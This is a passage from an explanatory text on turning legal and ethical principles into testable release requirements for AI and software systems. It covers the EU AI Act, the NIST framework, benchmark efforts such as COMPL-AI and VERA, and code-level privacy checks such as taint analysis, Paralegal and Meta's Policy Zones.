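The EU's AI Act comes closest to a release gate in its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses people for loans. The rules apply to a system with an intended purpose, which fits the view that safety depends on use. General-purpose models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro fall under a separate chapter, so the Act regulates both systems and models.

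Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and consider foreseeable misuse. It must then eliminate or reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, control the ones it can't eliminate, and give the organisations that use the system the information and, where appropriate, the training they need. Safety engineers have long preferred measures in that order because warnings depend on people reading them.

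Before the system goes on the market, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. "Prior defined" means the provider must choose the threshold before seeing the score. A "probabilistic" threshold allows some errors but limits how often they can occur.

Suppose a provider of recruitment software decides that its tool may wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified applicants, and that the rates for men and women may differ by at most two percentage points. In a test on 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women, the tool wrongly rejects 38 men and 61 women. The overall rate of 4.95% is within the first limit, but the rates for men and women, 3.8% and 6.1%, differ by 2.3 points, so the tool fails the second test. It would have passed if the provider had defined only the first metric, and Article 9 does not prescribe the metrics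 or the limits.

The testing paragraph also doesn't specify what happens if a system fails a test. The block on release comes from another part of Article 9, which requires the risk remaining after all the measures to be acceptable. For recruitment software and most of the other listed uses, the provider assesses this itself, without an outside body.

Article 15 requires the system to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, and cybersecurity includes resisting attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the training data. The provider must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 requires the instructions to also include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested.

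A declared figure is useful because the buyer can check it. An employer can run the recruitment software on its own past applications and compare the error rate with the one in the instructions. The employer may well find a higher rate, since its applicants differ from those in the provider's test. A provider can guard against complaints by declaring a higher error rate, but that makes the product harder to sell.

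### Dates and missing standards

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The main ones were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act before then. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

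One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026), and the Official Journal listed it in October (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026).

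EN 18286 changes rather little for a release gate. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) ties it to Article 17, which covers how a provider organises and documents its work. A provider can follow the standard and still have no agreed way to measure accuracy. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard on risk management under Article 9, went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. In October, every standard except EN 18286 was still in development, according to the European Parliament's briefing. Providers writing tests for Articles 9 and 15 now have to choose their own methods and may need to redo the work later.

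The process has also drawn criticism, including the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), which followed in late November. It matters who sits on these committees, because they may settle questions that the law left open. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the amendments more cosmetic than real and thinks that Brussels mainly bought itself time. That seems fair for Articles 9 and 15, since a later date doesn't define an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Even finished standards may not define it, because a standard that covers every sector can set out how to measure wrongful rejections but can hardly set a limit on them for a recruitment tool.

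### The voluntary counterpart from NIST

In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. It has four functions. "Govern" covers responsibilities and policies, "map" covers the system's context and possible harms, "measure" covers metrics and tests, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the results. In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists twelve risks, including leaks of personal data and easier access to information about weapons.

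In one respect the framework is closer to a gate than Article 9 is, because under "manage" the organisation explicitly decides whether development or deployment should proceed. Under "measure", it has to show that the system is safe, that the system can fail safely, and that the remaining risk is within the organisation's risk tolerance. NIST deliberately lets each organisation set that tolerance, so one recruiter could accept a wrongful rejection rate of 2% and another 20%, and both could follow the framework.

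## Writing a principle as a measurable non-functional requirement

NIST's framework lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate. To enforce that decision with a gate, someone has to write it as a requirement that another person can test. Most such requirements are non-functional, a term that engineers have used for decades without agreeing on its meaning. Glinz looked for a definition in thirteen standards, books and other sources for *On Non-Functional Requirements* (2007). Two of them left the term undefined, and the rest disagreed on points such as which constraints it covers.

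Glinz, a computer scientist at the University of Zurich, defined a non-functional requirement as "an attribute of or a constraint on a system". An attribute is either a performance requirement, which concerns time, speed or volume, or a requirement for a specific quality such as security. A constraint rules out solutions that would meet all the other requirements. For example, a law requiring an insurer to keep its records inside the EU imposes a constraint, because the software would work just as well with the records elsewhere. The definition in SEBoK's *Non-Functional Requirements (glossary)* (2025), part of a guide to systems engineering, mentions only attributes and characteristics. Glinz's definition suits privacy better because many privacy requirements are legal constraints.

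To classify a requirement, Glinz asks why someone stated it, and its wording doesn't matter. He gives three versions of one rule, which run roughly as follows:

- The system prevents any unauthorised access to customer data.
- The probability that an unauthorised person gets access to customer data is below 10⁻⁵.
- The database gives access to customer data only to users whom it has authorised by user name and password.

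Many definitions would call the password rule functional, because it describes behaviour. Glinz classes all three as security requirements, but their wording determines how a team can check them. The team can only judge whether the general version is met, but it can measure the probability and check the password rule with an ordinary test. The password rule is the easiest to automate and also the narrowest, since a thief with a stolen password does not violate it. The probability is closer to what the customer cares about, but it means little until someone specifies whether it refers to one guess by a passer-by or a year of attempts by a professional.

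### Goals that a system can only meet well enough

In the 1990s John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon, computer scientists at the University of Toronto, developed a method for handling qualities that are hard to put into numbers. They treated these qualities as "softgoals", goals with no sharp line between success and failure. They borrowed the word "satisfice" from the economist Herbert Simon to describe a design that meets a softgoal well enough.

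Suppose a health insurer is building an assistant that answers customers' questions about their cover. An analyst draws a graph with softgoals at the top, such as "protect customers' privacy" and "resolve complaints fairly". The design options go below, with arrows showing which goals each option helps or hurts. Deleting every conversation after an hour helps privacy but makes complaints harder to resolve fairly, because nobody can check what the assistant told the customer. The team weighs these effects, picks an option and keeps the graph to explain the choice.

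A graph like this can't block a release, because two reviewers can read the same arrows and disagree about what is good enough. The other tradition gives each requirement a numeric acceptance criterion, like the support desk's 30 days. A script can enforce that number, but the number doesn't show what the team gave up for it. It makes sense to use the graph to choose the requirement and the number to check it, and to file them together.

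Li, Horkoff, Mylopoulos and colleagues (2014) brought the two traditions closer together. In their modelling language, a quality *q* assigns a system *s* a value *q*(*s*) on some scale. A requirement defines an acceptable region *R*, and the system meets it if *q*(*s*) lies in *R*. The language can also express requirements on how well a system fulfils another requirement. This is useful for language models because a developer cannot honestly promise that an assistant will never give dangerous advice, but can promise that it does so on at most 1% of certain prompts. In that case *q* is the share of those prompts that lead to dangerous advice, and *R* is the range from 0 to 0.01.

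### Privacy and safety in the ISO standards

Lists of qualities often come from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard that ISO (2023) revised in November 2023. It divides product quality into nine characteristics: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, interaction capability, reliability, security, maintainability, flexibility and safety.

Safety is new in this edition, and its five sub-characteristics fit the insurance assistant quite well. "Operational constraint" would mean that the assistant answers only questions about cover. "Risk identification" would mean recognising that a customer is describing an emergency, and "hazard warning" would mean telling that customer to call an ambulance. "Fail safe" would mean handing the conversation over to a human if the medical filter stops working. "Safe integration" would mean staying safe after the insurer connects the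 assistant to its booking system.

Privacy is not one of the nine. The closest entry is confidentiality, which is part of security. The shoe shop's location database would have scored well on confidentiality.

ISO/IEC 25059 extends the model to AI systems. Its current edition dates from June 2023, five months before the main standard added safety, so its product model has no safety heading either. National bodies finished voting on a draft second edition in March 2026, and the European version, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, is expected to be published in July 2027. The draft adopts the safety heading and adds six sub-characteristics for AI, including robustness, transparency and "intervenability", the degree to which an operator can step in quickly enough to prevent harm. Privacy appears only in a note to "societal and ethical risk mitigation", which belongs to a separate model of quality in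 use. The draft recommends using its characteristics to check whether a set of requirements is complete. A team that uses the product model for this check will notice missing safety requirements but not missing privacy requirements.

The draft also states that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances", which implies that requirements for them will often be rates, but it doesn't set those rates. ISO/IEC 25058, a companion document on how to measure these qualities, dates from 2024, and ISO is already working on a replacement.

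### What a testable requirement has to state

If two people are to test a requirement in the same way, it needs seven entries:

- **Object.** The test can apply to the data, the trained model or the whole system. When Habibullah and Horkoff (2021), in *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, asked practitioners which of these they had in mind, one thought only of the machine-learning part. The difference can be large. A model may give bad advice on 4% of prompts, while the complete assistant, with a filter on its answers, does so on 0.5%.
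- **Metric.** This is a formula together with a rule for what to count. Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019), in *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, give the example of mean time between failures, which is operating time divided by the number of failures. The division is easy, but people can disagree about what counts as a failure.
- **Test population.** These are the inputs that the result is supposed to cover. Kuwajima and Ishikawa recommend splitting them into meaningful groups, because one total can hide a serious weakness, as the recruitment tool's overall error rate hid the gap between men and women.
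- **Threshold.** The team should set this pass mark before seeing any results, as the AI Act demands for high-risk systems.
- **Confidence.** Because a test covers only some inputs and a language model's answers vary, the requirement has to specify how strong the evidence must be.
- **Version.** This covers the system, the test set and the scoring rules, since stricter scoring can change a result as much as a new model can.
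- **Owner.** One named person may change the other entries or grant a waiver. Without an owner, the engineer whose release is stuck may well be the one who adjusts the threshold.

### Two requirements for a health-insurance assistant

The insurer wants its assistant to follow two principles, "collect only what is needed" and "do not give dangerous medical advice". The table shows one way to write them as requirements. The insurer chose all the numbers.

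| Entry | "Collect only what is needed" | "Do not give dangerous medical advice" |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | For each type of question, the assistant asks for and stores only the data fields on an approved list | At most 1% of prompts from a named set yield disallowed advice, at 95% confidence |
| Object | The whole assistant, including its logs | The whole assistant: model, instructions and filters |
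| Metric | Number of conversations with a field outside the list | Share of prompts whose answer a nurse marks as disallowed under written rules |
| Test population | 400 scripted conversations, 20 for each of 20 types of question | Prompts drawn at random from the named set |
| Threshold | 0 | 1% |
| Confidence | None stated; one violation fails the build | 95% |
| Version | Code, model and field list | Model, instructions, filters, prompt set and scoring rules |
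| Owner | Head of customer service, advised by the data protection officer | Medical director |

Each type of question has its own field list because the data the assistant needs depends on the question. A customer looking for a nearby dentist has to give a postcode but not a policy number, while a customer disputing a bill has to give both. A single list for all questions would allow the assistant to ask the first customer for a policy number too.

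Even so, the test misses much of what "needed" means. It doesn't check whether the fields on the list are themselves needed. It also treats "message text" as one field, though customers can write anything in a message. Someone asking about physiotherapy may mention a miscarriage or a drinking problem, and the assistant will store it without breaking the rule. The insurer could remove such details before storage, but it would then need another requirement for how often the removal may fail.

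For the advice rule, "95% confidence" means that an assistant whose true rate on the set is above 1% would pass the test at most 5% of the time. To pass, the assistant therefore has to score below 1% by a margin that depends on the number of prompts.

The word "dangerous" became "disallowed", which means whatever the written rules list, such as naming a dose or telling a customer to stop taking a prescribed drug. This helps the nurses agree with each other, but it introduces several gaps:

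- Every violation counts the same. Suggesting a slightly high dose of vitamin C costs as much as telling someone with chest pain to wait until Monday.
- An assistant that refuses every question passes perfectly. The insurer needs a second requirement, for instance that the assistant answers at least 95% of ordinary questions about cover.
- Some dangerous answers aren't medical advice. If the assistant wrongly tells a diabetic customer that the policy doesn't cover insulin, the customer may go without it.
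- A rate hides the number of people. If customers send 200,000 messages a month that resemble the prompts in the set, a 1% rate means 2,000 bad answers a month.

The two rules also conflict. The most realistic test prompts would be real messages from customers, but those contain health data, and testing is a new use of that data that the customers may not expect. Inventing the messages instead protects privacy, but the test set then resembles real use less closely. A softgoal graph would have a place to record this conflict, which the table lacks.

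### From the AI Act's principles to benchmarks

In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, attempted the same kind of translation for the entire AI Act. They sorted the Act's duties under six ethical principles from its preamble and turned them into eighteen technical requirements for language models. They linked twelve of these requirements to public benchmarks (ready-made evaluations) and tested twelve models.

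Two principles dropped out before testing began. The preamble mentions accountability as a seventh principle but doesn't define it, so the researchers left it out. They also derived no requirements from the principle of human agency and oversight, because they were testing models on their own, and whether a person can oversee an AI system depends mostly on what surrounds the model.

Some benchmarks follow the law more closely than others. The Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and the corresponding benchmark is a reasonable test of this. It asks the model 74 yes-or-no questions, some of them misleading, and counts how often it denies being human. The Act also requires that organisations using a high-risk system can interpret its output. No available method explained the answers of large language models well enough, so Guldimann and colleagues measured calibration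 instead. A well-calibrated model that is 80% sure of its answers is right about 80% of the time. This is useful information, but it does not explain why the model gave a particular answer, such as rejecting a loan application.

Two of the tests gave all twelve models the same score. On user privacy, every model scored 1, the best possible result, so a release gate based on this test would have let them all through. The test gives a model some context, such as a person's name, and checks whether it produces private information, such as that person's email address. It found no memorised data in any model, which the researchers attribute to the limits of current benchmarks. On traceability, which here means that software can recognise the model's text as machine-made, every model scored 0 because none had a built-in watermark, and a release gate based on that test would have blocked them all.

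COMPL-AI also sets no pass threshold. It provides an object, metrics and test populations, and leaves its users to set the threshold and assign an owner.

### What happened to the other six

The French bank BNP Paribas and Dalhousie University in Canada built a dashboard on top of COMPL-AI for staff who approve AI systems but don't write code. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes how the dashboard handles the six requirements that have no benchmark.

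| Requirement | In COMPL-AI | In VERA |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome) | No score, for lack of a clear definition | Named reviewers assess it against a rubric |
| Explainability | No score, for lack of adequate tools | Named reviewers assess it against a rubric |
| Environmental impact | A form about training, used to estimate energy and carbon | Measured energy use of the test run |
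| Summary of risks | A summary of benchmark results | A signed-off form tied to the test run |
| Summary of evaluations | A summary of benchmark results | A signed-off form tied to the test run |
| General description | A form | A signed-off form tied to the test run |

So five of the six still depend on people, and VERA labels them as attestations so that nobody mistakes them for measurements. This is sensible for a requirement that is hard to quantify, because a named reviewer can at least explain a judgement. The sixth now has a number, but it covers only the energy used in the bank's own test run, which was less than 0.02 kWh per model. The Act, however, requires developers of general-purpose models to document the model's energy consumption, and a bank that downloads someone else's model can't measure the energy used to train it.

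VERA also combines four scores into a "Trust Factor" from 0 to 100. The weights are 0.35 for resistance to cyberattacks, 0.25 for avoiding toxic output, and 0.20 each for privacy and robustness. For Mistral 7B, one of four small open models in the trial, this gives

100 × (0.35 × 0.500 + 0.25 × 0.596 + 0.20 × 0.728 + 0.20 × 1.000) = 67.0.

This was the highest total of the four, although Mistral had the worst toxicity score. The privacy and robustness scores were the same for all four models. The privacy check scanned invented bank documents and did not test the model, and the robustness score came from a simple substitute for a test that the setup couldn't run. Together they contributed 34.6 points to every total, more than half of each, so a team that used the total as a release gate would mostly be checking two constants. Quériaux and colleagues disclose the problems with both checks and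 call the total a navigational summary, not a verdict.

The researchers also tested whether the dashboard makes results easier to read. Ten people answered six factual questions about an evaluation from its raw files, then six similar ones from the dashboard. They got 27 of 60 right with the files and 42 of 60 with the dashboard. Practice may explain part of the gain because everyone used the files first, and nine of the ten were AI researchers, not the compliance staff for whom the bank built VERA. People did worse with the dashboard on one type of question. Only three correctly counted how much the evaluation had covered, compared with seven using the files. This is worrying because an approver who misjudges coverage may not notice that nobody tested a requirement.

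### What developers do with a principle

Habibullah and Horkoff's study shows how little of this was routine in the winter of 2020–21, when they interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in industry. The interviewees could name many qualities that mattered to them, such as fairness and explainability, but some didn't know the term "non-functional requirement", and few had established ways to define or measure such requirements. Benchmarks have multiplied since, so the interviews are mainly of historical interest.

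More recent evidence points to organisational problems. For *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, mostly at Germany's Fraunhofer institutes, interviewed ten experts and collected fifteen survey responses about turning AI Act duties into testable requirements. The respondents considered the Act highly relevant, but their organisations often had no structured way to record which duties applied, pass legal changes on to projects, or trace a duty through to evidence. Fifteen responses are too few to estimate how common this is.

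Published documentation shows a similar gap. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compares 26 AI ethics guidelines with ten model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. Seventeen of the guidelines call for developers to explain how they protect people's privacy. None of the ten cards does this, though all describe the quality of the model's data, training or results. A developer may protect privacy without writing about it, but then people who use the model can't check whether it was protected.

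The most direct evidence on what happens when developers receive a bare principle comes from a laboratory study. Horstmann, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Sorry for bugging you so much*, paid 30 professional developers to work on a health app for up to five hours. Three of the tasks had a privacy problem built in:

- Delete a user's account. The app also kept a backup, which still contained the user's data.
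- Finish a search function for doctors. Without a filter, any doctor could look up any patient.
- Send advertising emails. The app had no way for users to consent to them.

Of the 90 submissions, 79 did not comply with the GDPR. The researchers told one group nothing about privacy, asked a second to comply with privacy rules, and gave a third the same request plus a privacy expert on chat. The first group made 3 attempts at a compliant solution, the second made 6 and the third made 8, each out of 30. Only four of the ten developers with access to the expert asked whether their solution complied, and some developers worried about being a burden.

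The task descriptions gave clear acceptance criteria for the functional work but at most a general instruction about privacy, and the developers mostly delivered the functional work. No group in the study had precise privacy requirements, such as "after deletion, the backup contains no record of the user", so the study can't show how much those would have helped.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) comes closer to testing this, though for security instead of privacy. Farinha gave coding agents, AI systems that write software, the requirements relevant to each task from a versioned security manual. The requirements came without example code, and the system that selected them had no access to the tests. On 59 Python tasks, the number of programs that passed every security test rose from 26 to 46. This suggests that the model could often write secure code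 but had failed to infer that the task required it.

The gain in usable programs was smaller. The number that passed all the functional tests fell from 25 to 20, while the number that passed everything rose from 12 to 18, which could be due to chance. Percentages can also mislead. In a second benchmark, with 28 larger web applications, the share of working applications that withstood every attack rose from 65% (17 of 26) to 86% (18 of 21), mostly because fewer applications worked.

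Six applications worked without the requirements but failed with them, four because they were too strict. One required passwords of at least eight characters, while the benchmark's test logged in with "pass1". Judged by the security manual, these four failures were false blocks, because the applications met the requirements and the functional tests relied on weaker behavior. When the instructions instead named the exact weaknesses the benchmark would test, 23 of the 28 applications were both working and secure.

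Farinha wrote the manual himself, used older Claude models and generated one solution per task, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the password failure is familiar from ordinary projects, where one person writes the requirement and another has already written the tests. A team that adds a requirement has to search its existing tests for assumptions that contradict it, or its release gate will reject compliant programs.

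## Checking code and data flows for privacy

The health insurer tested its list of approved data fields with 400 scripted conversations. A script can also check the source code before anyone runs it. This takes fewer resources and covers parts of the program that the conversations don't reach. But whether a use of data is lawful often depends on facts that aren't in the code.

### What a script can find in source code

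The simplest checks each cover one place. A script can search database definitions for field names such as "email" or code for logging statements that mention personal data, or it can read a retention setting. Logs are worth checking separately because developers add to them freely while debugging, and more people may have access to the logs than to the customer database.

Such checks depend on names, so they can miss a diagnosis stored in a field called "notes". They can also miss the statement `log(request)`, which writes out a customer's whole request, including the email address, without containing the word "email". Schema annotations, which are labels in the database definition that describe what each field holds, help with the "notes" field. A gate can reject any new field that lacks a label, much as Facebook's tooling required a deletion instruction for each new edge type. A developer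 can still choose the wrong label.

Checking the logging statement requires data-flow analysis, also called taint analysis. The team lists the sources, where personal data enters the program, and the sinks, where data leaves it, such as logs, files and network requests. The analysis marks each value from a source, and every value the program computes from it, as tainted. It then reports any path by which a tainted value reaches a sink.

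Suppose the insurer allows diagnoses to go to its claims database and nowhere else, and a developer adds a line that sends them to an analytics company:

```
# Label and rule, stored with the code
customer.diagnosis   has label   HEALTH
HEALTH               may go to   claims_db

# The change (+ marks the new line)
  d    = customer.diagnosis
  note = "Follow-up: " + d
  claims_db.save(note)
+ analytics.send(note)

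# The check, run on every pull request
for each path from a labelled field to a destination:
    if the rule for that label does not list the destination:
        block the merge and print the path
```

The analysis taints `d`, then `note`, because the program builds `note` from `d`. It finds that `note` reaches two destinations, only one of which is on the list, so the script blocks the merge. Searching the new line for the word "diagnosis" would have found nothing.

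The developer can now delete the line or add the analytics company to the rule. Adding it takes a few seconds, so the requirement's owner should have to approve any change to the rules. That way, a particular person is accountable for the decision to share diagnoses.

A small change to the code can defeat a simple version of this check. If the program sends the text "group 7" to the analytics company whenever the diagnosis is diabetes, it copies no part of the diagnosis, but the company can still work out who has diabetes. An analysis that also follows conditions will catch this, but it will raise more false alarms because much of what a program does depends on some condition.

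Taint analysis can also miss data flows when its lists of sources and sinks are incomplete. FlowDroid, a taint analysis tool for Android apps, finds paths only between the methods on its lists, as *Automated Generation of Accurate Privacy Captions From Android Source Code* (2026) describes. If nobody has listed the analytics company's method, the change passes the check. The researchers work around this by first collecting likely sinks with heuristics and then running the taint analysis on those.

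### Checking that a deletion happens

Some privacy requirements make a flow of data mandatory, unlike the insurer's rule, which forbids one. For example, when a user closes an account, all of that user's data has to reach code that deletes it. *Paralegal* (Adam, Zech and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from Brown University that can check this in Rust programs. One of the paper's examples is a real bug in Plume, a blogging application, which deleted a departing user's profile and posts but not their comments.

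With Paralegal, a privacy engineer writes a policy using markers, terms such as "user data" and "deletes", and a developer attaches the markers to the matching parts of the code. The tool builds a graph of which values in the program depend on which others, then looks for a path from each type of user data to a deletion. Plume's comments had no such path, so the tool reported an error.

In the researchers' walk-through, the first policy doesn't fit the program. It requires user data to reach something marked "deletes", but Plume has one function that prepares a deletion query and another that executes all queries. Marking the preparing function would let a program pass even if it never ran the query, while marking the executing function would make any query count as a deletion. The developer and the privacy engineer then write a stricter policy together, which requires that a deletion query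 exist for every type of user data and that the program execute it. The privacy engineer doesn't know how Plume's database code works and needs the developer's help to make the requirement testable.

Adam and colleagues tried Paralegal on eight real applications. It would have caught five known bugs and found two that nobody had reported, but these results don't measure how many others it missed. They also ran it on more than 1,000 commits from two and a half years of work on one application, Atomic. The markers rarely needed changing and the policy never did. This stability matters because developers soon switch off a check that breaks with every redesign. Paralegal runs in seconds, which is fast enough for a gate on each code change.

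Even this much evidence is unusual. *SoK* (Wijesundara, Warren and Arachchilage, 2025) reviewed tools and methods that help developers protect privacy, but only those that developers, or students with a software background, had used in a study. Of the 7,428 publications found in a search of digital libraries, 22 qualified.

### One line of code, lawful or unlawful

Android apps can read a phone's device identifier with a single line:

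`String deviceId = telephonyManager.getDeviceId();`

*GDPR-Bench-Android* (Ran, Zhang and Tang, 2025) uses this line to show the gap between law and code. An employer might run it to manage the phones it issues to staff and lock stolen ones, while an advertiser might run it to track people without their consent. The two uses differ in purpose and consent, and the evidence for those may be in another file, on a consent screen or in a contract.

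A script can at least look for a consent check before the call. Formal-AST, a rule-based program by Ran and colleagues, reports a violation of Article 6 of the GDPR if code collects device data and contains no consent check. But consent is only one of the six legal bases for using personal data under Article 6. The employer would probably rely on another, so the rule would wrongly block its app. The rule could also pass an app it should block. Some spyware obtains permission by describing a keylogger, which records everything the user types, as a "System Settings" service. The code then contains a consent check, but the user hasn't knowingly agreed to the keylogging.

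Written privacy policies have the same problem. *The Privacy Quagmire* (Zhao, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) opens with a lawyer and a computer scientist discussing a company's promise never to share personal data except with the user's consent or to comply with the law. The lawyer sees a rule with two ordinary exceptions, but the computer scientist's analyser reports a contradiction because nobody has defined "required by law" for it.

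Zhao and colleagues built a system that translates such policies into formal logic but leaves vague terms as named placeholders. The placeholders show where a person still has to decide what a term means, which would be hidden if the program chose a definition itself. The system extracted hundreds of data practices from TikTok's and Meta's privacy policies, but the resulting formulas were too complex for the software meant to check them. For now, the method is better at locating judgement calls than at verifying compliance.

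### How well automated methods find GDPR violations

Ran and colleagues also measured how well software can recognise violations. They collected 1,951 violations of 23 GDPR articles from 15 open-source repositories. Three graduate researchers annotated the code, and a senior expert in technology and law validated their work. More than half of the violations, 1,044, come from one program, a tool for spying on Android phones. Ran and colleagues included spyware because its violations are clear, so the benchmark's violations are probably easier to recognise than those in ordinary business software.

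They tested eleven methods: eight language models, Formal-AST, a language model that first retrieves similar examples, and an agent that can search the code and look up GDPR articles. In one task, the method ranks the articles that a file, a module or a line violates, and "accuracy" below is the share of cases in which its top answer is correct. In the other, it has to name every article that a snippet of code violates. The score for this is the macro-F1, which the researchers calculate as follows. For each article *c*, precision *P* is the share of the method's reports that are right, and recall *R* is the share of real violations that it reports. Then

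F1(*c*) = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

and the macro-F1 is the plain average of F1(*c*) over all articles.

| Method | Accuracy on files | Accuracy on lines | Macro-F1 on snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using GPT-4o | **17.38%** | 50.84% | 1.61% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.74% | **61.60%** | 1.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.21% | 40.01% | **5.75%** |
| GPT-4o | 3.86% | 57.45% | 3.18% |
| GPT-4o with retrieval | 7.34% | 56.87% | 4.16% |
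| Formal-AST (rules) | 9.79% | 1.86% | 0.95% |

The figures in bold are the best of all eleven methods. No method did well throughout, and Qwen, the best on single lines, was among the worst on files, even though a file usually contains more violations and so gives a model more correct answers to hit. Ran and colleagues attribute this to the models' reliance on local patterns, such as a call that opens the camera, which are harder to pick out in a long file. Formal-AST struggles with single lines instead, because many of its rules look for something missing, like a permission check, and a single line can't show that.

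The line-level result of 61.60% is also less impressive than it looks. The 1,951 records cover 887 separate snippets, and 442 records cite Article 6. A program that always answered "Article 6" would be right for about half of the snippets, so 61.60% is a modest improvement if the line-level cases are similar. The retrieval method had an even larger advantage, because its library contained all the benchmark's annotated examples, apparently including the ones in the test, but it did no better on lines than GPT-4o alone.

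The macro-F1 may understate performance because it gives Article 16, which has one violation, as much weight as Article 6, which has 442. If the average runs over the dataset's 23 articles, a method with an F1 of 33% on the four most common articles and zero on the others would score 5.7%. Some of the labels are also debatable. One record cites Article 32, which covers security, because the code doesn't document its use of the camera, but Article 30 is the one that covers record-keeping.

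For a blocking gate, the biggest problem is that every item in the benchmark contains a violation. The results show how often a method identifies the right article in code with a violation, but not how often it flags clean code. That rate matters a lot because most changes are clean. Suppose 20 of a company's next 1,000 code changes violate the GDPR, and a checker catches 60% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It blocks 12 bad changes and 49 good ones, and lets 8 bad ones through. Four out of five blocks are false, so developers will soon look for a way around the gate.

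Newer models would probably score higher, but even a better model can't read a consent screen that isn't in the file. Ran and colleagues recommend such methods for flagging risks early, not for exhaustive audits.

*Surfacing Hidden Privacy Risks in Code* (Aloraini and Haslam, 2026) describes a similar experience at Microsoft, with language models that review pull requests for one mistake, code that grants access to data unless a developer explicitly blocks it. The models were tested on nine production repositories with more than 183,000 methods (named blocks of code). Adding retrieval of known examples more than doubled the number of confirmed problems, but the false-positive rate did not improve significantly, and the researchers had to take care not to overwhelm the human reviewers. This kind of checker is better suited to commenting on a pull request than to blocking it. The insurer's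 rule about diagnoses can block a merge because the team has already decided which destinations are allowed.

### Policy Zones at Meta

Policy Zones is a runtime control that Meta built to enforce purpose limitation, the principle that an organisation may use data only for the purposes it stated when collecting it. It is part of Meta's Privacy Aware Infrastructure programme. Meta had previously relied on if-statements in code and access lists for each dataset. Engineers had to keep auditing these checks as the code changed, and the checks did little to control where the data went after someone had read it.

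The new system starts with labels. In an example from Meta, an engineer attaches the label MESSAGING_DATA to the component that logs when Messenger delivered each message. A central configuration lists the purposes that the label allows. Meta also controls who may create, attach or remove labels, since anyone who could remove them freely could get around the system.

Derived data must be at least as restricted as its source. If *L*(*x*) is the set of labels on a dataset *x*, and a job computes *y* from *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the rule is in essence

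*L*(*y*) ⊇ *L*(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*x*ₙ).

A purpose is then permitted for *y* only if every label on *y* allows it. For example, if messaging data may be used for spam detection and reliability work, and location data may be used for spam detection and local search, a table that combines the two may be used only for spam detection.

Most jobs in Meta's data warehouse are queries in SQL, the standard database language. Suppose an engineer writes a query that counts how many messages each user sent per day and stores the counts in a new table. Before the query runs, a parser identifies which tables it reads and writes, and a policy service compares their labels. If the new table lacks the MESSAGING_DATA label, the system may add it automatically when the intention is clear. Otherwise the engineer gets an error message that suggests fixes. When the flow passes, the service issues a cryptographically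 signed token, which the storage system checks before it opens the tables.

AI training jobs follow the same rule. A job takes on the label of the data it reads and passes that label to its intermediate files and the finished model, so a spam filter trained on messaging data carries the MESSAGING_DATA label. The check applies to the whole job, not to individual rows. It restricts what people may use the model for, but not what the model's outputs reveal about its training data. Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025) describes how the company extended its data-flow tracking to generative AI products.

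Enforcing a new label immediately could break live products, so Meta starts in logging mode, which records violations without blocking them. A companion tool simulates the effects of enforcement. For each violation, engineers can label the destination, cut off the flow, or declare that no restricted data passes through it. After resolving every violation, they turn on enforcement, and the system blocks any new ones, including those from code written later.

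Declaring a flow harmless is called reclassification, and without it the system would become useless. For example, a table containing the total number of messages sent worldwide in a day inherits the MESSAGING_DATA label from its source, and so does everything computed from that table, even though the total reveals nothing about any one person. Engineers call this label creep. *Policy Zones* (Waye, 2025) lists label creep and managing reclassification in practice among the main design challenges.

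Reclassification is also the step where the principle is easiest to violate. A mistaken reclassification is a false pass that all later datasets inherit. Meta therefore sets separate rules for each label. These may require expert review or a technique such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change an output. Bugs in the code can weaken the protection these techniques provide. USENIX's *PEPR '26 Conference Program* (2026), from a conference on privacy engineering, includes a talk on a testing framework that found 13 bugs in 11 open-source differential privacy libraries.

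### What Policy Zones cost and what went wrong

Meta says Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets, analyses tens of millions of data flows a day, and performs trillions of consent checks an hour.

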